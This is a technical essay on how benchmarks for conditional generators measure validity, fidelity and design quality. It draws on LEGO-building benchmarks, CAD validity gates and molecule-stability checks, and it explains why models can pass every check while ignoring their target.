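# Validity and Fidelity in Generative Benchmarks: How Outputs Can Pass Every Check and Miss the Target

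## Validity, fidelity and design quality are different properties

A conditional generator takes an input, called the target or condition, and produces an output to match it. The target may be a line of text, a three-dimensional shape, a protein pocket, or a theorem in ordinary language. A matching output could be a picture of what the text describes, a molecule that fits the pocket, or a formal statement with the same meaning as the theorem. In many domains the output must also obey hard constraints, which are rules it either satisfies or breaks. For example, code must compile, and two bricks in a toy model cannot occupy the same space.

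Benchmarks for these generators usually report one score for validity, which is how well an output obeys the rules, and another for fidelity, which is how closely it matches the target. A system can have a perfect validity score and a fidelity score near zero. This is easy to overlook because good systems do well on both. Neither score measures design quality, which is how good an output is as a design of its kind.

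### Two functions

Let c be a target, g a generator, and x = g(c) its output. Validity depends only on the output, with V(x) = 1 if x passes every hard rule and V(x) = 0 otherwise. Fidelity depends on both the output and the target, and F(x, c) ranges from 0 (no match) to 1 (a complete match).

V(x) does not depend on the target c, so a generator can ignore c and still produce only valid outputs. Suppose a generator g returns the same valid output x₀ for every target. Then V(g(c)) = V(x₀) = 1 for every c, and its validity rate is 100% on a benchmark of any size. Its average fidelity is the mean of F(x₀, c) over all the targets, which is high only if x₀ happens to suit most of them. A perfect validity rate therefore does not show whether a generator uses its target.

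Some constraints do depend on the target. A prompt may require the word "harbour" in a poem or limit the number of parts in a brick model. Such a requirement belongs to validity only if a program can check it, for example by searching for the word or counting the parts. Whether the bricks look like a pelican is a question of fidelity, even when the prompt specifies a pelican. If r stands for the checkable requirements in a target, validity becomes V(x, r). The argument about constant outputs still holds, but only across targets where one output can satisfy every r.

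### How BrickBench measures each property

BrickBench, released in October 2026, is a benchmark in which AI systems design LEGO models from text. Kulits, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated its 300 prompts with a language model and checked them by hand. One asks for a pelican riding a bicycle. The prompts cover ten topics, such as castles, trains and animals, and fall into three settings of 100 prompts each. In the Model setting, a build may have at most 400 parts. In the Set setting, it must have between 400 and 4,000, the scale of a large retail set. The Alt-Build setting restricts the system to the 783 pieces of one retail box, mostly basic bricks and plates.

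A program tests validity by checking the setting's part limit, looking for collisions (parts whose shapes overlap by more than a small tolerance), and simulating the build under gravity. The simulation treats each group of connected parts as one rigid body, and the build fails if any point moves more than three quarters of a stud's height, about 1.2 millimetres. It does not model how firmly studs grip. Kulits and colleagues acknowledge that a build that balances in the simulator might sag or fall apart on a table, so V is only a proxy for physical validity.

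Validity doesn't depend on the prompt's description. Only the part limit varies between prompts, and a single design can meet all three limits. A plain block of exactly 400 pieces from the Alt-Build box, stacked so that it stands, would count as valid for all 300 prompts, including the pelican.

Kulits and colleagues measure fidelity by having a language model break each prompt into yes/no questions about the objects it names, their attributes and the relations between them. Gemma 4 31B, a model that reads both images and text, answers the questions from eight rendered views of the build. The questions depend on one another, so if there is no knight, the question about the colour of the knight's armour fails too. A build's score is the fraction of its questions that it passes.

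The benchmark also includes pairwise ratings, in which a judge model compares two builds for the same prompt, using four views of each, and makes two separate choices. For alignment, or fidelity, it picks the build that better matches the prompt. For design, it picks the build that uses its pieces better, without access to the prompt, by the standard of an official LEGO set and regardless of subject. Kulits and colleagues convert the wins into Elo ratings, on which a system rated d points above another is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, or about 64% for a 100-point lead.

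Neither the questions nor the ratings take validity into account. A model full of overlapping parts is scored only on its pictures, which makes it possible to see when an invalid model still does well on fidelity or design quality.

### Valid but unfaithful, and faithful but invalid

BrickGPT is a language model that places toy bricks one at a time. In *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text*, Pun, Deng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on stable brick structures and gave it a decoder that rejects colliding bricks and backtracks when a finished structure would collapse. BrickBench includes it only in the Model setting, where all 100 of its builds are valid but satisfy just 2.4% of the questions.

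GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose coding agent from OpenAI, showed the opposite pattern. Kulits and colleagues normally give agents BrickAgent, a set of tools for placing parts and testing the result. In one experiment, they gave Luna only the part library and a primer on the file format. One build in 300 was valid. The average build had 156 pairs of colliding parts and was in 83 disconnected pieces, yet the builds satisfied 81.3% of the questions.

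| System | Prompts | Valid | Questions satisfied | Alignment rating | Design rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrickGPT | 100 (Model) | 100% | 2.4% | 129 | 528 |
| BrickNet-14B | 100 (Model) | 26%, stability not tested | 18.0% | 485 | 952 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with tools | 100 (Model) | 100% | 82.1% | 897 | 889 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with tools | 300 (all) | 100% | 79.2% | 917 | 879 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, without tools | 300 (all) | under 1% | 81.3% | not given separately | not given separately |

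The BrickGPT row and the row for Luna without tools cover different sets of prompts, so they don't compare the two systems directly. They do show that validity and fidelity each occur almost without the other. The joint success rate, the share of targets for which an output is both valid and faithful, would be at most one in 300 for Luna without tools, and at most 2.4% for BrickGPT if "faithful" means satisfying every question.

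The split between validity and fidelity does not depend on BrickBench's prompts or its validity checker. *BrickWright* (Pun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested BrickGPT and a later Luna model, GPT-6 Luna, on 512 captions of human-made LEGO models. It measured fidelity with VQAScore, the probability that a vision model answers yes when asked whether a picture shows what the caption describes. BrickGPT was valid on 99.0% of the captions and had a VQAScore of 0.066, while GPT-6 Luna, without the researchers' toolkit, was valid on 8.6% and scored 0.650. Ava Pun is first author of both the BrickGPT and BrickWright papers, so BrickGPT's low fidelity score does not come from a rival group.

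Whether a system loses fidelity when it gains validity seems to depend on the agent and its tools. With BrickAgent, GPT-5.6 Luna went from almost no valid builds to valid builds on every prompt, but the share of questions it satisfied fell from 81.3% to 79.2% and its combined rating fell by 62 points. Kulits and colleagues suggest that requiring buildable models limits what Luna can express. The tools raised the validity of the stronger GPT-6 Astra from 40% to 100%, while its question score rose slightly and its rating changed by less than the margin of error. In the BrickWright experiments, GPT-6 Luna improved on both properties, reaching 100% validity as its VQAScore rose from 0.650 to 0.695.

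### Design as a third property

Two builds can both stand up and show a recognisable pelican, even though one is a clumsy stack and the other uses its parts ingeniously. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report that valid models from *DailyBrick*, their system for generating LEGO models with assembly instructions, still had inconsistent colours, excessive repetition and unintended asymmetry.

In BrickBench, five of the eleven agents produced a valid build for every prompt, but their design ratings range from 879 to 1,299. That gap implies that the judge would prefer a build from the highest-rated of the five to one from the lowest-rated about 92% of the time.

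Fidelity does not fully explain the differences in design rating either. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Flash satisfy similar shares of the questions, 85.9% and 85.2%, and Sol is valid on every prompt while Qwen is valid on 90%. Yet Qwen has the higher design rating, 1,057 against 988, a difference larger than the margins of error. *BrickNet* (Kulits and Schmid, 2026) provides a starker contrast with BrickNet-14B, a model trained on LEGO models designed by people. BrickNet-14B avoids collisions on only 26% of prompts and satisfies 18% of the questions, but its design rating in the Model setting is 952, against 889 for Luna with tools. The intervals overlap, so the two are best treated as roughly equal on design, although BrickNet-14B trails Luna by more than 400 points on alignment.

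For most agents, the alignment and design ratings are close together. Stronger agents may simply be better at both, or the judge may rate recognisable objects as better designed despite its instructions. Even so, the judge's design ranking of nine agents agreed with a human ranking on 34 of 36 pairs. Kulits and colleagues derived the human ranking from 4,080 design judgments by 102 raters, who compared builds for the same prompt.

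In a separate study, five raters familiar with LEGO design saw pairs of builds, one by an AI system and one by a person, and had to say which was the person's. They chose correctly in 323 of 360 pairs (90%). Kulits and colleagues interpret this as a gap in design quality. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the raters judged who made each build rather than how good it was, and the researchers matched the pairs on number of parts but not on subject. The study also included BrickGPT and BrickNet-14B, whose output may be easy to spot, but the result does not depend on these weaker systems. Raters mistook GPT-6 Astra's build for the human one in only 4 of its 21 pairs, even though the system is valid on every prompt and satisfies 95% of the questions.

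### What BrickGPT's low score can mean

The score of 2.4% does not establish that BrickGPT ignores its prompts, because BrickGPT is limited to far fewer parts and positions than BrickBench covers. It uses eight types of rectangular brick, all of the same height, on a grid of 20 × 20 × 20 units. BrickBench's Model setting allows 14,441 types of part. Real LEGO models also use hinges, axles and ball joints, which, as Kulits and Schmid point out, put parts at angles and positions that a grid cannot represent.

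The training data were narrow as well. The Carnegie Mellon University Generative Intelligence Lab's *Model Card for BrickGPT* lists 21 object categories, including chairs, guitars, mugs, trains and vessels but no animals, and warns that performance outside them may be limited. Pun and colleagues also left colour out of the training captions and add it in a separate step, and BrickGPT's builds in BrickBench have one colour each. The structure of the questions magnifies any failure, because a build without a recognisable pelican fails both the question about the pelican and every question that depends on it. A crude attempt at a pelican and a generic block can therefore both score zero.

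BrickGPT's results are very different on prompts from its own dataset. Pun and colleagues tested it on 250 held-out prompts, and all the structures it generated were valid and 98.8% were stable. They report stability separately, whereas BrickBench counts it as part of validity. They measured fidelity with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and with DINOv2, which they used to compare pictures of the output with pictures of the reference structure for the same prompt. BrickGPT and Hunyuan3D-2, a general 3D generator whose shapes the researchers converted into bricks, both scored 0.324 on CLIP. BrickGPT scored slightly higher on the DINOv2 comparison, at 0.880 against 0.868. Within its own categories, then, BrickGPT's output matched the prompts about as well as the output of a much more general system.

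These numbers are not on the same scale as BrickBench's. A CLIP score of 0.324 does not mean that a build satisfies 32% of its prompt, and subtracting 2.4% from it does not show how much BrickGPT loses on unfamiliar prompts. Even scores in the same table may not be comparable. Zhang and colleagues list a CLIP score of 0.322 for BrickGPT beside a VQAScore of 0.048, but they combine published results with new measurements made under different protocols.

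*Prompt-to-Product* (2025), a robot-assembly project that uses BrickGPT for its designs, offers a closer comparison. It reports an average CLIP score of 0.248 for BrickGPT on 36 prompts from a user study, well below 0.324, and attributes poor results on open-ended prompts to the limited training categories. That explanation may be incomplete, because the participants worked within ten categories, such as cars and bookshelves, that are all among the 21 on which BrickGPT trained. Their requests were unusual within those categories, such as a car with five wheels or a bookshelf in the shape of a tree. BrickGPT's trouble with these prompts seems to be in following the specific details.

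BrickBench's results also suggest that a limited vocabulary doesn't fully explain BrickGPT's low score. Ten of the 100 Model prompts are about trains, a category BrickGPT covers. BrickGPT averaged 2.4% over all 100 prompts, so even if every question it satisfied came from those ten, it would have satisfied only about 24% of the questions on trains. A high score also doesn't require a great variety of parts. GLM 5.3 Flash, the weakest agent in the benchmark, used 27 parts of about ten types in its average Model build and satisfied 66% of the questions, though it could choose those types from the full library and use colour.

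The evidence shows only that BrickGPT's builds do not match BrickBench's prompts and that its perfect validity did not reveal the mismatch. We cannot tell from the score alone how much of the mismatch comes from targets BrickGPT could not express, from prompts unlike its training data, or from a weak dependence on the prompt. Separating these causes takes a different experiment, such as scoring the same builds against other prompts as well as their own.

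### The word "quality"

Research on generators uses "quality" for all three properties and for mixtures of them. In BrickBench, "design quality" means how well a build uses its pieces, regardless of what it depicts or whether it stands. *Prompt-to-Product* reports better "quality" of design generation for a modified BrickGPT, based on the share of prompts that yield a design the paper's robots can build, which is a form of validity, and the CLIP score, which measures fidelity. *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (2026) uses "generation quality" for what improves when physical checks move from the decoder into training, a meaning much closer to validity.

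Engineering benchmarks use "quality" in yet another sense. *Bike-Bench*, by Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and colleagues, sets ten objectives and 40 constraints for generated bicycles, covering matters such as structure, aerodynamics, ergonomics and aesthetics. A good design there is largely one that performs well on calculated measures, whereas in BrickBench it is one that a judge prefers on sight. A claim that one generator produces "higher-quality" output than another therefore means little unless the reader knows how quality was measured.

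The remedy is to measure these properties separately. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (2023), a review of metrics for generative models in engineering, recommends separate assessments of constraints, quality and conditioning (how a generator uses its target). From here on, "validity" means passing the checks that a program can run, including any the target adds. "Fidelity" means how well an output matches its own target, which the literature also calls alignment, adherence or faithfulness. "Design quality" means how good an output is of its kind, judged separately from validity and fidelity, and "quality" appears without "design" only in quotations.

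## Why a generator gives much the same answer to every target

BrickGPT's low score on BrickBench left open how far its builds depend on the prompt. Mutual information measures this kind of dependence. For a target C and an output X, it is

I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C | X),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is the amount by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about which target produced it. With ten equally likely targets, the initial uncertainty is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). An output that could have come from only one target removes all of that uncertainty. An output that was equally likely under all ten removes none.

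Several features of a model and its training can bring the mutual information between target and output close to zero. Output filters and rewards for passing checks can add to this effect, but it also occurs without them.

### The most likely answer may be a generic one

A model that has learned probabilities still needs a rule for choosing an output. It can sample, so that an answer with probability 0.2 comes up a fifth of the time, or it can look for the most likely answer. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) describes two common ways to approximate the second. Greedy decoding takes the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at each step, and beam search keeps several partial answers and extends the best of them.

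Suppose there are ten equally likely targets and one generic answer with probability 0.2 under each. Every target also has ten specific answers, each with probability 0.08 under that target and zero under the others. The model therefore puts 80% of its probability on answers specific to the target, but the generic answer is still the most likely single answer for all ten targets. A decoder that picks the most likely answer returns the same output every time, so the mutual information between target and output is zero. Sampling from the same model produces an answer that identifies the target 80% of the time, so the mutual information is 0.8 ln 10, or about 1.84 nats.

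Now suppose a second model has only ten specific answers in total, one per target, and gives each a probability of 0.08 whatever the target is. The generic answer still has probability 0.2 and is the most likely. This model is blind to the target, because its probabilities are the same for every target. Sampling makes its outputs more varied, but their mutual information with the target remains zero.

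The generic answer is the most likely output in the informed model because the good answers split the probability among themselves. If n equally likely specific answers share the remaining probability, the generic answer is the most likely once its own probability exceeds 1/(n + 1), which is about 9% for ten specific answers and 1% for a hundred. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) argues more generally that the more valid outputs vary, the less noise it takes to make a degenerate output the most likely one, even in a perfectly trained model. Open-ended targets are therefore the most vulnerable to this problem, since their valid outputs vary the most.

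Machine translation is an extreme case, because the most likely translation is often an empty string. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) discusses this finding and shows that models rarely produce the empty string when sampling. It appeared among 1,000 samples for at most a third of the inputs, and for those inputs only 1.2 times on average. *MAP's not dead yet* found that the most likely output of a given length was almost always good, so searching for a likely answer can work well once degenerate candidates are excluded.

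### Generic replies in dialogue models

Early neural chatbots had the same problem. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. When the input asked for a name, the model assigned "I don't know" an average log-likelihood of −0.91 and "My name is Robert" −1.55. "I don't know" appeared in 0.45% of the training sentences, which is a large share for one phrase when the alternatives are so varied. Four stock strings made up 32% of the standard model's replies to film dialogue.

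Li and colleagues kept the trained model and changed the score by which it chose a reply x to a message c:

log p(x | c) − λ log p(x).

The second term penalizes replies that are likely regardless of the message, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ten-target example, the generic answer has an overall probability p(x) of 0.2 in both models. A specific answer has a p(x) of 0.008 in the informed model, which can produce it for only one target in ten, and 0.08 in the blind model.

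| λ | Generic answer, either model | Specific answer, informed model | Specific answer, blind model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.61 | −2.53 | −2.53 |
| 0.5 | −0.80 | −0.11 | −1.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |

The informed model switches to specific answers once the weight λ passes about 0.28. In the blind model, the generic answer leads until λ reaches 1, where all the answers tie. Above 1, the specific answers overtake it, but by the same margin for every target. No value of λ helps, because the blind model contains no information about the target.

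The penalty can favour ungrammatical sentences, because fluent ones also have a high p(x). Li and colleagues therefore applied it only to the first few words of a reply, which largely determine the rest. They also tried an equivalent score that uses p(c | x), the probability of the message given the reply. A program can compute that only for a finished reply, so they had the ordinary model produce a long list of candidates and then reranked them. Reranking fails if every candidate is generic.

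Both methods raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human reply. On film dialogue, the direct penalty raised it from 1.28 to 1.74, and reranking raised it to 1.44. On Twitter conversations, reranking did better, raising BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22, and human judges preferred its replies to the standard model's. However, the judges had instructions to favour specific replies, which partly explains their preference. A reply can also avoid the stock phrases without suiting the message. The model with the penalty answered "I'm losing my grip" with "I'm the only one in the world."

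Researchers still use the same subtraction. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) ranks possible diagnoses by how much a patient's report raises the probability of each, compared with a prompt that leaves the report out. Setting the weight on the subtracted term to 0 brings back a bias towards common diagnoses, while a weight above 1 can lower the ranking of common diagnoses that are correct. Grammar is not an issue because the system scores a fixed list of diagnoses.

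*Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to each token as a language model writes. The method replaces the model's score z with (1 + α)z − α·z_prior, where z_prior is the token's score with no preceding text, and adds a separate penalty for repetition. Dividing the first two terms by 1 + α gives the 2015 formula with λ = α/(1 + α). Because z_prior does not depend on the words already written, the method discounts common words, whereas the 2015 formula discounts common sentences. Ding and colleagues found that standard decoding on the Qwen3-8B model picks one of the two top-ranked tokens far more often than human writers do, and that their method narrows the gap. They also report more varied and coherent text, but these measures do not show whether the text follows a prompt more closely.

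### Repetition within one prompt

Most recent work on sameness in language models is about repeated answers to a single prompt, which is a different fault from giving similar answers to different targets. A generator that gave each of ten targets its own fixed answer would show no variety within any target, yet the mutual information between target and answer would be at its maximum of 2.30 nats.

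This repetition is hard to remove. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.5-Flash for diverse teaching materials cut Self-BLEU, a measure of word overlap among outputs, by 33.6%, but the score was still 66.2% higher than for materials written by people. For mathematics problems, 25% to 51% of the improvement disappeared when the researchers masked details such as numbers, which suggests that the models had achieved some of it by changing the figures in the same problem.

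Models seem to start giving similar answers early in training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) compared versions of the OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models from successive training stages on 100 open-ended prompts. Answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and even base models converged under certain prompts. A vague target makes answers more alike. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) found that chapters became less alike when a detailed prompt with a specific author persona replaced a bare request for the opening of a literary novel.

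Some of the similarity comes from the prompt, because any two answers to it share a topic. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) documents homogeneous answers to open-ended questions from real users. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) then showed that on 30 of 50 prompts, answers with different ideas had an average similarity above 0.7, the threshold used in the earlier paper. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) addresses this by also measuring the distance between random pairs of responses as a reference. High similarity within a prompt is evidence that a generator ignores its target only if outputs for different prompts are just as similar.

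### Decoders that learn to ignore their input

Some models never come to depend on their input at all. The best-known case is posterior collapse in variational autoencoders. An encoder in such a model turns each example x into a probability distribution q(z | x) over codes z, and a decoder reconstructs x from a code. Training maximizes

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The reconstruction term rewards codes that help the decoder. The KL divergence penalizes each example's distribution of codes for differing from a standard distribution, p(z), that is the same for every example. Averaged over the examples, this penalty is at least the mutual information between x and z, so if it is zero, the codes carry no information about x.

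Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, found that most of their training runs on text ended with the penalty at zero. Their decoder could predict each word fairly well from the words before it, and early in training the codes were noisy and of little use. The decoder learned to ignore the codes, and the encoder then received almost no signal for improving them.

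Bowman and colleagues tried two remedies. They phased in the KL penalty from zero during training, and they hid some of the preceding words from the decoder so that it had to rely on the code. With both remedies, the model's total loss on test sentences was 101, of which the KL penalty was 2, compared with 100 for an ordinary language model without codes. When they hid all the preceding words, the decoder had little information besides the code and used it more. The KL penalty rose to 15, and the total loss was 125, compared with 135 for an equally restricted language model.

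A benchmark's targets come from outside, whereas these codes come from the example itself, but the incentive to ignore them is similar. A decoder that can guess the next brick from the bricks already in place gains little from using the prompt. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the information an output shares with its condition is often small compared with everything the model has to store. A model can also ignore the condition without making its output look bad. In *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders* (2019), decoders trained to a low KL value relied less on the code and produced sentences that were repetitive but mostly plausible.

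The objective may cause collapse, as may the course of training. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive that collapse occurs when the noise variance the decoder assumes exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction where the data vary most. If that variance is 4 and the decoder assumes noise of variance 5, the model can treat all the differences between examples as noise. A gradual training schedule that ends with the same objective would not remove this cause. *λ-VAE* (2026) instead proposes a remedy that equalizes variances.

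Generative adversarial networks (GANs) can ignore the target for a different reason. A generator produces examples, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In a conditional GAN, both networks receive the target, and the discriminator has to judge whether an example fits the target as well as whether it looks real, as *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (2026) explains. If the discriminator learns to judge only realism, the generator can pass its check with realistic output unrelated to the target. *Collapse Resistant Deep Convolutional GAN for Multi-Object Image Generation* (2019) warns that generators may learn to ignore the target in this way.

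Conditional GANs can also collapse within a target. *Diverse Image Synthesis from Semantic Layouts via Conditional IMLE* (2018) attributes this to training data with only one reference image per input, which draws the generator towards that image and away from other good ones. In *Collapse by Conditioning* (2022), Shahbazi, Danelljan and colleagues found that adding class labels could cause collapse on small datasets where training without labels worked well. They avoided it by starting without labels and adding them gradually. Collapse can also affect some targets more than others. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes collapse in rare classes, which an average dominated by common classes would hide.

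### Averaging under uncertainty

A model trained to minimize squared error has a different reason to give similar answers. When several outputs would suit a target, the prediction with the lowest expected error is their average. For a target C, a correct output Y and a prediction f(C), let m(C) = E[Y | C] be the conditional mean. Then

E‖Y − f(C)‖² = E‖Y − m(C)‖² + E‖m(C) − f(C)‖².

The model cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when f(C) = m(C). The average may not resemble any correct output. For example, if half the suitable pictures show a bird facing left and half show it facing right, their pixel average is a blur.

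The correct outputs for different targets can have the same average. Suppose they are −1 and +1 for one target and −2 and +2 for another, with equal probability in each pair. The best prediction under squared error is 0 for both targets, so the prediction has no mutual information with the target, although the correct outputs would identify it. A validity rule that accepts any number from −3 to 3 would pass this prediction. Other rules may reject an average, since the average of two legal brick positions may put a brick inside its neighbour.

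*PredRA* (2026), a method for translating one type of medical image into another, uses this derivation to justify having one part of the system predict what the input determines and another add a controlled amount of random detail. The derivation describes an ideal predictor, and the paper does not assume that its trained network reaches the exact mean.

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps, also train on squared error. They avoid blurry final images because each step starts from a partly formed picture, which leaves the network fewer possibilities to average over.

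### Classifier-free guidance

Diffusion models have a widely used method for strengthening the condition. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to predict noise both with and without the target, by replacing the target with an empty token in a random share of training examples. At each generation step, the network makes both predictions for the noisy image z, and the sampler combines them as

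(1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z).

Guidance pushes the image away from what the model would produce with no target. With w = 0 there is no guidance. Larger values of w approximate sampling in proportion to p(x | c) · [p(x | c)/p(x)]^w, which favours outputs that are more likely under this target than in general. The most likely output under this formula also scores highest in the 2015 dialogue formula with λ = w/(1 + w).

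In the informed model from the ten-target example, guidance of strength w leaves the generic answer's weight at 0.2 and changes each specific answer's weight to 0.08 × 10^w. At w = 1, the generic answer's share of samples falls from 20% to 2.4%, and mutual information rises from 1.84 to 2.25 nats. In the blind model, p(x | c) equals p(x), so guidance has no effect at any strength.

The method also suppresses some good answers. Suppose one of a target's ten specific answers suits one other target equally well. Its overall probability is then 0.016 instead of 0.008, and its weight becomes 0.08 × 5^w. At w = 3, it is one-eighth as likely as each of the target's other specific answers, although the model originally gave them all the same probability.

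Experiments show a similar loss of variety. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that raising the guidance weight in Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5 lowered two measures of it, recall and the Vendi score. According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), strong guidance early in generation reduces variety across whole images, while strong guidance late makes fine details more alike.

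Real samplers do not follow the formula exactly, which has made the loss of diversity hard to analyse. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved a simplified case in which the outputs for a target form several clusters, while the outputs without a target form one broad cloud. Guidance exaggerates the features of each cluster and draws samples towards a prototype, the output the model would produce from zero noise. In their solution this pull is limited, so some variety remains.

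The researchers tested the prediction on FLUX-Klein-9B, an image model, with prompts whose outputs split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. Zero noise produced badly distorted images for some prompts, so they used noise without its coarse structure as a stand-in for the prototype. As guidance increased, more of the images matched the prototype's version, but the other version did not disappear. Guidance thus makes images for one prompt more alike, even as it increases the prompt's influence on them.

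### Ignoring, misreading and being unable to build

Three systems could each score 100% on validity and almost zero on fidelity for different reasons. The first builds a plain block whatever the prompt. The second misinterprets its prompts and builds a lifting machine when "crane" means the bird. The third correctly interprets a request for a bird but also builds a block, because it has only a few rectangular bricks or its decoder rules out the shapes it needs.

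Mutual information between targets and outputs can distinguish a generator that ignores the target from one that misreads it. A system that always gave each target its neighbour's answer would have the highest possible mutual information and no fidelity. But if a generator understands the target and is unable to build it, mutual information can't distinguish this from ignoring the target, because outputs that look the same don't show what the system understood. Telling these two cases apart requires evidence from outside the restricted output.

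Without tools, GPT-5.6 Luna produced builds that were faithful but invalid, which suggests that it understood the prompts but failed at the construction. Kulits and colleagues also tested Luna with tools and a limit of 100 parts on 512 captions from the earlier BrickNet benchmark. Luna had a VQAScore of 0.732, close to the 0.748 of the human-made models that the captions describe, while BrickGPT scored 0.050. The human-made models show that people can build what these captions describe from real LEGO parts, but not that BrickGPT's eight types of brick are enough.

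A system's mistakes can also help show whether it ignored its prompts. Every agent in BrickBench satisfied at least 91% of the questions about colour, but between 49% and 83% of those about texture. An agent that ignored its prompts could hardly get so many colours right, so the agents' texture errors more likely come from misreading the prompts or from the difficulty of building textures.

Another approach is to ask for the same knowledge in a different form. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tested nine models that handle both text and images on questions that can be answered in either form, and found a persistent gap in performance between the two. *GIR-Bench* (2025) reports that models often have the knowledge an image requires but do not use it when drawing. For example, they may draw a landmark correctly when the prompt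 names it but fail when they have to work out the landmark from the prompt.

A system can answer correctly in text about its target and still produce an image that does not reflect it. *GIR-Bench* points out that many of these models connect a capable language model to a separate image generator through a narrow interface. The language model may interpret the prompt correctly while the image generator receives too little of it to act on.

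## Writing the validity check and catching empty passes

To interpret a validity rate, readers need to know what the check rejects. A good check fails broken outputs and passes sound ones. It also catches empty passes, which are outputs that satisfy every rule because they contain little or nothing that could fail. To write such a check, a benchmark builder lists the rules, puts them in order, sets a tolerance for each measurement and requires a minimum amount of content.

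### Gates for CAD programs

Computer-aided design (CAD) shows how to divide a validity check into stages. Many systems generate a part as a program, often in Python. A geometry kernel, the software that computes solid shapes, then runs the program to build the part. Zhan (2026), in *MIRAGE-CAD*, puts such programs through five gates in sequence:

1. The program parses as Python.
2. It runs without an error.
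3. It builds a solid.
4. The solid passes the kernel's own validity test.
5. The kernel exports the solid as a STEP file, a standard format for exchanging CAD models.

Zhan reports the passes at each gate as a share of all attempted queries, including those that failed an earlier gate. A comparison of two versions of the system on 2,500 test parts shows why this matters. The full version predicts how the part was constructed and writes a plan before the code, while the direct version goes straight from the input to the code. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

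| Version | Parses | Builds a solid | Exports | Exports, as a share of solids built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.5% | 70.0% | 66.2% | 94.6% |
| Direct | 97.6% | 35.4% | 34.6% | 97.7% |

The direct version produces only about half as many usable files, even though it scores higher on parsing and in the last column. Its export rate in that column is high because most of its failures happen at earlier steps and are no longer counted.

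Running cheap gates first saves computing time, because expensive gates then see fewer outputs. If gate i costs cᵢ and a share pᵢ of the outputs reaching it pass, the average cost per output is

c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …

When two gates can run in either order and their results are independent, first run the one that takes less time per rejection, cᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), where cᵢ is the gate's running time and pᵢ is its pass rate. A one-second test that rejects 5% of outputs takes 20 seconds per rejection, and a five-second test that rejects half takes 10. Running the five-second test first averages 5.5 seconds per output, compared with 5.75 for the reverse order. The order is often fixed, however, because a program has to parse before it can run. Checking also stops at the first failure, which hides any later faults, so the log should record the gate at which each output stopped.

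*CADENGBENCH* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) adds a re-import test. A program passes the benchmark's first check if it runs, creates at least one valid solid and exports a STEP file that the software can read back in. The re-import is needed because the kernel may successfully export a file that is unreadable.

Eight models each attempted 300 parts, and 1,030 of the 2,400 programs (43%) passed this check. Only 432 programs (18% of the total) also met the engineering requirements, which include dimensions and feature counts taken from a reference part, as well as general manufacturing rules. For example, walls must be at least 1.0 mm thick, and holes must be at least 2.0 mm wide and no deeper than eight times their diameter. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better on both checks.

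Like the plain block in BrickBench, a plain cube would pass Zhan's gates and the re-import test no matter what was requested. Zhan measures geometric fidelity separately, and Singh and colleagues' engineering requirements depend on the target.

### Setting tolerances

Physical rules usually involve a measurement with an allowed error, which can be set so strictly that real objects fail. Nikitin, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *GEOM-Drugs Revisited*, examined the tests used with GEOM-Drugs, a dataset of about 300,000 drug-like molecules in three dimensions. One popular test compares the distances between atoms with a table of typical bond lengths. In the dataset itself, 86.5% of atoms pass but only 2.8% of molecules do, so a generator that reproduced the dataset perfectly would score 2.8%. The molecule rate is so low because a molecule fails if any of its atoms does. If atoms failed independently,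 a molecule of 25 atoms would pass with probability 0.865²⁵, or about 2.7%.

Another popular test was too lax. It checks valency, the number of bonds an atom forms, which for neutral carbon is almost always four. Bonds in aromatic rings, such as benzene, count as about 1.5 each, but the code for a model called MiDi rounded them down to 1. MiDi's developers apparently built the table of allowed valencies with the same faulty calculation, so the table accepted the wrong totals. It also accepted impossible atoms, including neutral carbon with a valency of three. At least four later models used the same code.

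Correcting the calculation and the table lowered the scores slightly. The share of stable molecules fell from 0.935 to 0.899 for EQGAT-Diff and from 0.980 to 0.969 for SemlaFlow. The models' ranking stayed largely the same, but most models score above 0.9 on this test, so an error of a few hundredths can be as large as the gap between competing models.

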